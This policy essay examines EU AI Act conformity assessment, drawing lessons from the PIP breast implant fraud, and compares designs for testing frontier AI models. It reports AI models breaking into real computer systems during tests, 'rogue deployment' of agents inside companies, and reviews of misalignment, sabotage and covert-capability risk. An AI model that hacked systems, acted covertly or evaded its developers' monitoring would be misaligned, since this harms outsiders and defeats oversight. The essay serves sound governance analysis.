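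Biometric systems could face greater difficulties, although Team-NB does not discuss them. The duties for these systems begin in December 2027, eight months earlier, and the transitional arrangement for product-law bodies does not cover them. Without complete standards, every new face-recognition system will need a body designated under the AI Act. DEKRA's accreditation gives it a head start, but if only one company were designated, no competitor could limit its prices or take over its certificates.

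A shortage also affects the quality of assessments. A body with a two-year waiting list can turn away a careless provider and still have enough work, so scarcity may make it more independent of its customers. But it has less time for each file, and governments that want products on the market have a reason to approve new assessors quickly.

### The PIP breast implants

The provider usually chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private companies under contract to the firms they assess. The best-known failure of this model in Europe involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer.

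PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved file. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence. French public inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

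Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice gave each side part of what it wanted:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
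- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law determined whether patients could claim damages from it.

The second point protects patients only if the assessor sees evidence that raises suspicion. An audit that relies on what the company chooses to show is unlikely to uncover such evidence.

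An AI provider could easily copy PIP's fraud by submitting a large, accurate model for assessment and then giving customers a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The provider would have no physical materials to hide, but the substitution would also be easier to detect. An assessor could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the approved one, or send test cases through an ordinary customer's account without telling the provider. Annex VII allows extra tests during periodic audits but does not require either check.

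The PIP scandal is stronger evidence against announced audits than against companies paying their own auditors. PIP deceived its auditors, and salaried officials who announced their visits and read the same files might have missed the fraud too. Payment still matters, because an assessor that might lose a customer has less reason to look for problems, whereas the French inspectors did not depend on PIP for their income.

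### Can the conflict of interest be controlled?

Accreditation and designation are meant to keep out incompetent or biased assessors, and defenders of private assessment cite them first. These checks are useful, but a supervisor that reviews an assessor's procedures and a sample of its files can miss a single customer who is lying. TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body throughout the years of the PIP breast implant fraud.

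Liability gives an assessor a financial reason to be careful. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have insurance, which would help a successful claimant get paid, but it does not give injured people a right to damages from them. After *Schmitt*, the outcome depended on the country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Someone wrongly identified by a face-recognition system would face the same uncertainty, and would also have to prove that a better assessment would have prevented the mistake.

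After the PIP scandal, legislators wrote auditor rotation into the Medical Devices Regulation to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with customers. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The notified body must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. These rules will apply to the stroke detector's manufacturer because its assessment follows medical-device law. The AI Act contains neither rule for biometric systems, so the Copenhagen company could send the same auditor to the same customer for a decade and announce every visit in advance.

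Public supervision works best if the supervisor checks products as well as paperwork. A notifying authority could have a laboratory retest a few certified systems each year and compare the results with the notified body's reports. If a body had accepted an error rate of 2% and the laboratory found 8% on similar data, the authority would have good reason to investigate.

Legislators could also separate paying for an assessment from choosing the assessor. They have already done something close to this for systems the AI Office supervises, where the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate. The body therefore has to satisfy the Commission, not the provider, to get more work. If the Commission uses this power well, the arrangement would be a good model for all biometric systems,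 although there would need to be enough notified bodies to choose from.

### Public facilities that help with testing

The EU also funds places where companies can test AI before they sell it. Four testing and experimentation facilities opened in 2023, for health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. Each is a network of sites in several countries. A company that makes a weeding robot, for example, can try the robot in real fields and get measurements the company could not afford to collect alone. The company can put the results in its technical documentation, but the facility does not certify the robot.

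Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which test products for market surveillance authorities and give them independent technical advice. An authority in a small country that suspects a problem with a credit-scoring system could use one instead of building its own laboratory, and would then decide what to do about the result.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time, following an agreed plan. Every member state must have access to at least one national or joint sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. Lithuania had launched pilots by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

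A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end it receives a report on what it did and learned. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report into account favourably, which can speed up an assessment. An authority that has advised a company for a year may be reluctant to find fault with the product later, so it would be sensible to have different officials advise the company and check the product.

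| Institution | What it provides | Can it give a binding verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and experimentation facility | Tests and advice for companies | No |
| Union testing support structure | Tests and advice for authorities | No |
| Regulatory sandbox | Supervised development and an exit report | Not on conformity, but the authority can stop dangerous testing |
| Notified body | A certificate or a refusal | Yes, if the system needs a certificate |
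| Market surveillance authority | Investigations and orders | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
| AI Office | The same, for the systems it supervises | Yes |

Member states must also prepare their market surveillance authorities to act as the notified body for police, immigration and asylum systems. The Act sets no specific deadline for this (Zenner, 2024). Such an authority doesn't lose fees by refusing a certificate, but it may be under political pressure to approve a system that another part of the government wants.

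Market surveillance authorities matter most for the systems that no notified body assesses. If an equality body suspects that a hiring tool discriminates against nurses who trained abroad, it can ask for the tool's documentation. It can also ask the market surveillance authority to have the tool tested, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* explains. By June 2026, all 27 member states had named the bodies that can make such requests, but many still had no market surveillance authority to receive them.

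## Who should test the most capable general-purpose models

OpenAI, the security firm Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute all tested how well GPT-6 Astra could hack into computer systems, but only OpenAI could decide whether to release it. The AI Act does not require a notified body or anyone else to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on the market. In the UK and the United States, developers submit their models for government testing voluntarily.

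Whoever runs a test makes choices that affect the result, such as how many attempts to allow and which tools to give the model. A developer has a financial reason to prefer choices that make its model look safe, but an outsider may lack the access or skill to choose well.

### The organisations that test now

| Organisation | Mandate | Access | Funding | Power after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
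| Developer | Its own safety rules, and the AI Act for models sold in the EU | Complete | Customers and investors | Can delay, restrict or withdraw the model |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand it by law | EU budget | Can order changes, a recall or a fine |
| Scientific Panel | Advise the AI Office and warn it of risks | Through the AI Office | EU budget | Can issue a formal alert |
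| UK AI Security Institute | Study and test serious AI risks for the government | By agreement with developers | UK government | Can advise and publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test for national security risks and develop methods | By agreement with developers | US government | Can advise and publish |
| International network of institutes | Compare and improve test methods | Through its members | Its members | None |
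| Private evaluators | Their own research aims or a contract | Whatever the developer grants | Donations or fees | Can publish, if the terms allow it |

The AI Office is the only outside tester on this list that can force a developer to act. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

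The Scientific Panel, which has up to 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office then decides what to do.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of these organisations but modest resources for this work, so it buys in much of its technical help. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluations. The UK institute had about £66 million a year and has a larger laboratory, but it has no power to stop a model's release.

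The UK institute's agreements give it access that customers don't get. In August 2026 it reported an incident from tests in which it ran Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Nine of the 43 runs affected outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards institute. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model, but it can download and test open models without permission, as it did with models from China's DeepSeek in 2025.

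The UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and five other members launched the international network in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get comparable results, for example when they test a model in several languages. Without comparable results, a developer could dismiss a bad result as a quirk of one laboratory's method. But the network cannot inspect a developer or require it to provide a model.

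METR, a private evaluator in Berkeley, California, is a non-profit that refuses funding from the leading AI developers. Other private evaluators, such as Irregular and the consultancy Accenture, are businesses. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As an outsider, it could ask all four competitors the same questions, which none of them could do alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

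METR's main way to respond to a bad result is to make it public. On 30 September, its president told a US Senate subcommittee about recent incidents with AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### The Code of Practice's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

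The second exception could become common. If five developers finish models in the same month and want the same two biosecurity teams, some developers will truthfully report that nobody was available.

The Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer uses these criteria to choose the evaluator, although the AI Office can question the choice. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so these criteria do not bind it, but the AI Act still requires it to evaluate any of its models with systemic risk.

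### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models. One part concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show an argument built on eight claims. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that is, to be able to do much harm unnoticed.
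- The misalignment Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If such hidden misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, so they could check whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had collected or described that evidence correctly.

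Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing the examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

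Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. Without knowing how often tests catch dangerously misaligned models, nobody can tell how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is one. Suppose that chance is 10% before testing, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers it to about 0.6% if the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 5% if they catch half.

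METR's reason for agreeing will also stop applying as new models become more capable. A model that cannot do much harm is safe even if it is misaligned, but for a more capable model, a reviewer has to rely on the alignment training and monitoring, which METR found less convincing.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but did neither. After the company commented on a draft, METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions. The publication of such a critical review suggests that Anthropic was not using its veto to silence criticism in this case. However, readers cannot know whether a developer with a veto has blocked harsher reviews.

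In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supported a low estimate of risk partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

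### More access, less to publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

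The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

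METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic conceded that the factor might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

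Employee-like access improves an assessment but does not make it easier for anyone else to check. An outsider with only the public report would have had no reason to doubt the August statement. METR uncovered the uncertainty through its access, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see.

### The incident Anthropic had missed

An outside evaluator can also be useful before it has assessed anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of its models' test runs) and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports.

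Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that there were no others. If the search had a 47% chance of spotting each incident, it would still find all four about 5% of the time. An evaluator could check the search better by hiding a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

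There are too many transcripts for people to read. Six evaluators who each read 200 a day would need about 30 years for the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. Random sampling could also miss many incidents. If evaluators checked a random 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan discarded and found no incident, up to one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 472,000, could still contain one. Evaluators therefore have to use AI to review the transcripts, preferably a model from a different developer than the one being tested.

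### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on dates in December with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

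| What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of their own to watch over the safety of their models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

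Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor might sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check. The standards it eventually uses will be the company's internal ones.

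Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise in testing the most capable models and are independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. It names METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as Anthropic's evaluators. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

Seven companies made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023. Some of those pledges called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and on average they earned little more than half the available points. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but the public has little assurance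 that companies are keeping promises nobody can check.

The accord is firmer than the 2023 pledges in that it has dates, so anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. The contract will be more informative than the auditor's name. A strong contract would prevent the company from blocking publication or dismissing the auditor partway through because of a bad finding.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text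 does not specify when outside testing is appropriate, so each signatory could apparently decide that for itself, along with who does the testing and by what criteria.

### Developers test and publish

The simplest design leaves testing to the developer and requires it to disclose the results. Developers know how they trained a model, can test it every week during training and do not have to send it to an outside tester. A White House official said of the companies' staff, "These people are not 12-year-olds," and argued that they have the expertise to do the testing (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

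Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, gives a different reason to focus on disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She sees valuable roles for outside evaluators but worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence is public, many researchers can debate it and develop better methods.

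Disclosure can also have some legal force. The California law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The main objection is that the developer decides what to test, how to interpret the results and often what to reveal. Henry Papadatos, head of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency was good but rested only on "their goodwill". A developer can also change its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic, one of which is that the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

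Anthropic's record supports both sides. The company published the incidents it found, including the embarrassing fourth one. But outside reviewers, not Anthropic, pointed out the miscounted survey answer and reported that the private estimate of its research speed was less certain than the public one.

### Developers choose an auditor

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared this arrangement to that of supervisors who work inside some banks.

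Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues set out a more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited examination of a system, and the fourth is continuous verification using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The plan recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Such a scale would stop companies from using the word "audit" for anything from a review of one report to a year of on-site work.

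The best argument for this design is that it can start immediately. METR was working inside Anthropic a month after Amodei's proposal, whereas a new law could take years. Developers are also more willing to open their systems to people they trust.

SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, considers the arrangement close to worthless, arguing that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

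Curi reports that METR investigated an AI-agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Others in the field pointed out that it is small and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to testing models.

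These ties are a problem, but a fairly manageable one, since METR could publish them and keep the people concerned off particular cases. Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access is harder to fix. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so the company cannot threaten to withhold fees, but METR needs its permission to do this kind of work. The comparison with banks is also weaker than it looks, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority and the bank cannot make her leave.

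### The state licenses auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a middle course in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk. Private organisations would develop ways to achieve them and apply for a licence. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed organisation. The government would check these organisations and withdraw the licences of those that do poor work.

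Fathom, an American non-profit organisation, promotes a version that uses "independent verification organisations". A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have given developers certified by such a body some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would have given developers a reason to take part, but it would also have covered a developer whose auditor had missed something obvious.

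Licensing combines public authority with private expertise. Several organisations could try different methods, so the state would not have to hire all the experts or write technical rules that soon went out of date. A developer could not end oversight by cancelling one contract, because it would need to find another licensed auditor.

But a developer could look for a lenient auditor. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to compete on how easy they are to satisfy, a weakness familiar from notified bodies and the PIP breast implants. The government could prevent this by assigning an auditor to each developer and collecting the fees itself, but that would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. There may also be too few good auditors for a competitive market.

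Licensing also depends on the criteria that Cotra finds missing. A licensing authority can test whether an organisation can competently measure hacking ability, because a model either gets into the network or doesn't. But the authority would struggle to decide which of two organisations was better at detecting a model's hidden aims.

### The state runs the tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares nine inspection systems in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, particularly those requiring access to a model's inner workings. These tests involve sensitive information and are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, security and tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

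Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. An intelligence agency can tell a state laboratory which steps of a cyberattack real attackers find difficult. A state laboratory also does not lose a customer when it reports a bad result.

The main objection to government testing is that governments may struggle to find enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of people, as in nuclear safety. Governments would have to recruit them from the same small pool as companies that pay far more.

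State laboratories also depend on politics. According to Curi, the White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself. An institute whose government wants AI companies to grow may hesitate to publish a damaging result, and a security service might want to conceal a model's hacking ability in order to use the model itself. Public ownership also does not prevent mistakes, as the nine runs of Claude Mythos 5 showed.

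### How the designs compare

| | Developers test and publish | Developers choose an auditor | The state licenses auditors | The state runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | High | High at a few organisations | Depends on how strict the licence is | High in the UK, uneven elsewhere |
| Independence | None | Partial | Good if the state assigns the auditor | Good from companies, weaker from politics |
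| Access | Complete | Can be deep, but the developer can end it | Can be a legal duty | By agreement now, but could be a legal duty |
| Capacity | Large | Small teams | Takes years to build | Limited by budgets and pay |
| Accountability | Weak without legal penalties | Mostly reputation and contract | The auditor can lose its licence | To ministers, parliaments and courts |

The best choice of tester depends on the risk. State laboratories are the strongest candidates to test for hacking and biological weapons, where secret information improves the test and a wrong result could affect national security. They should have a legal right to access the model, because a developer with something to hide is most likely to refuse a voluntary test.

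Licensed auditors would be well suited to checking internal controls, such as whether a company monitors its own agents or reports incidents on time, because that work takes many people but less knowledge of secret information. Until auditors are licensed, one chosen by the developer is better than none, provided the public can see the terms of access and what the company removed from the findings.

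None of the designs suits testing for misalignment well yet, because even METR's specialists could not say how reliable the tests were. Cotra's argument for publishing as much evidence as possible is strongest here. A licence or a government laboratory would give a verdict more authority without improving the method behind it.

Under existing law, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the Office, rather than the developer, could choose the evaluators, set the questions and decide how to act on the results. But it can do this only to investigate a systemic risk or to fill gaps in a developer's documents. Assigning an evaluator to every new model would probably require legislators to extend that power and fund the people who would use it.
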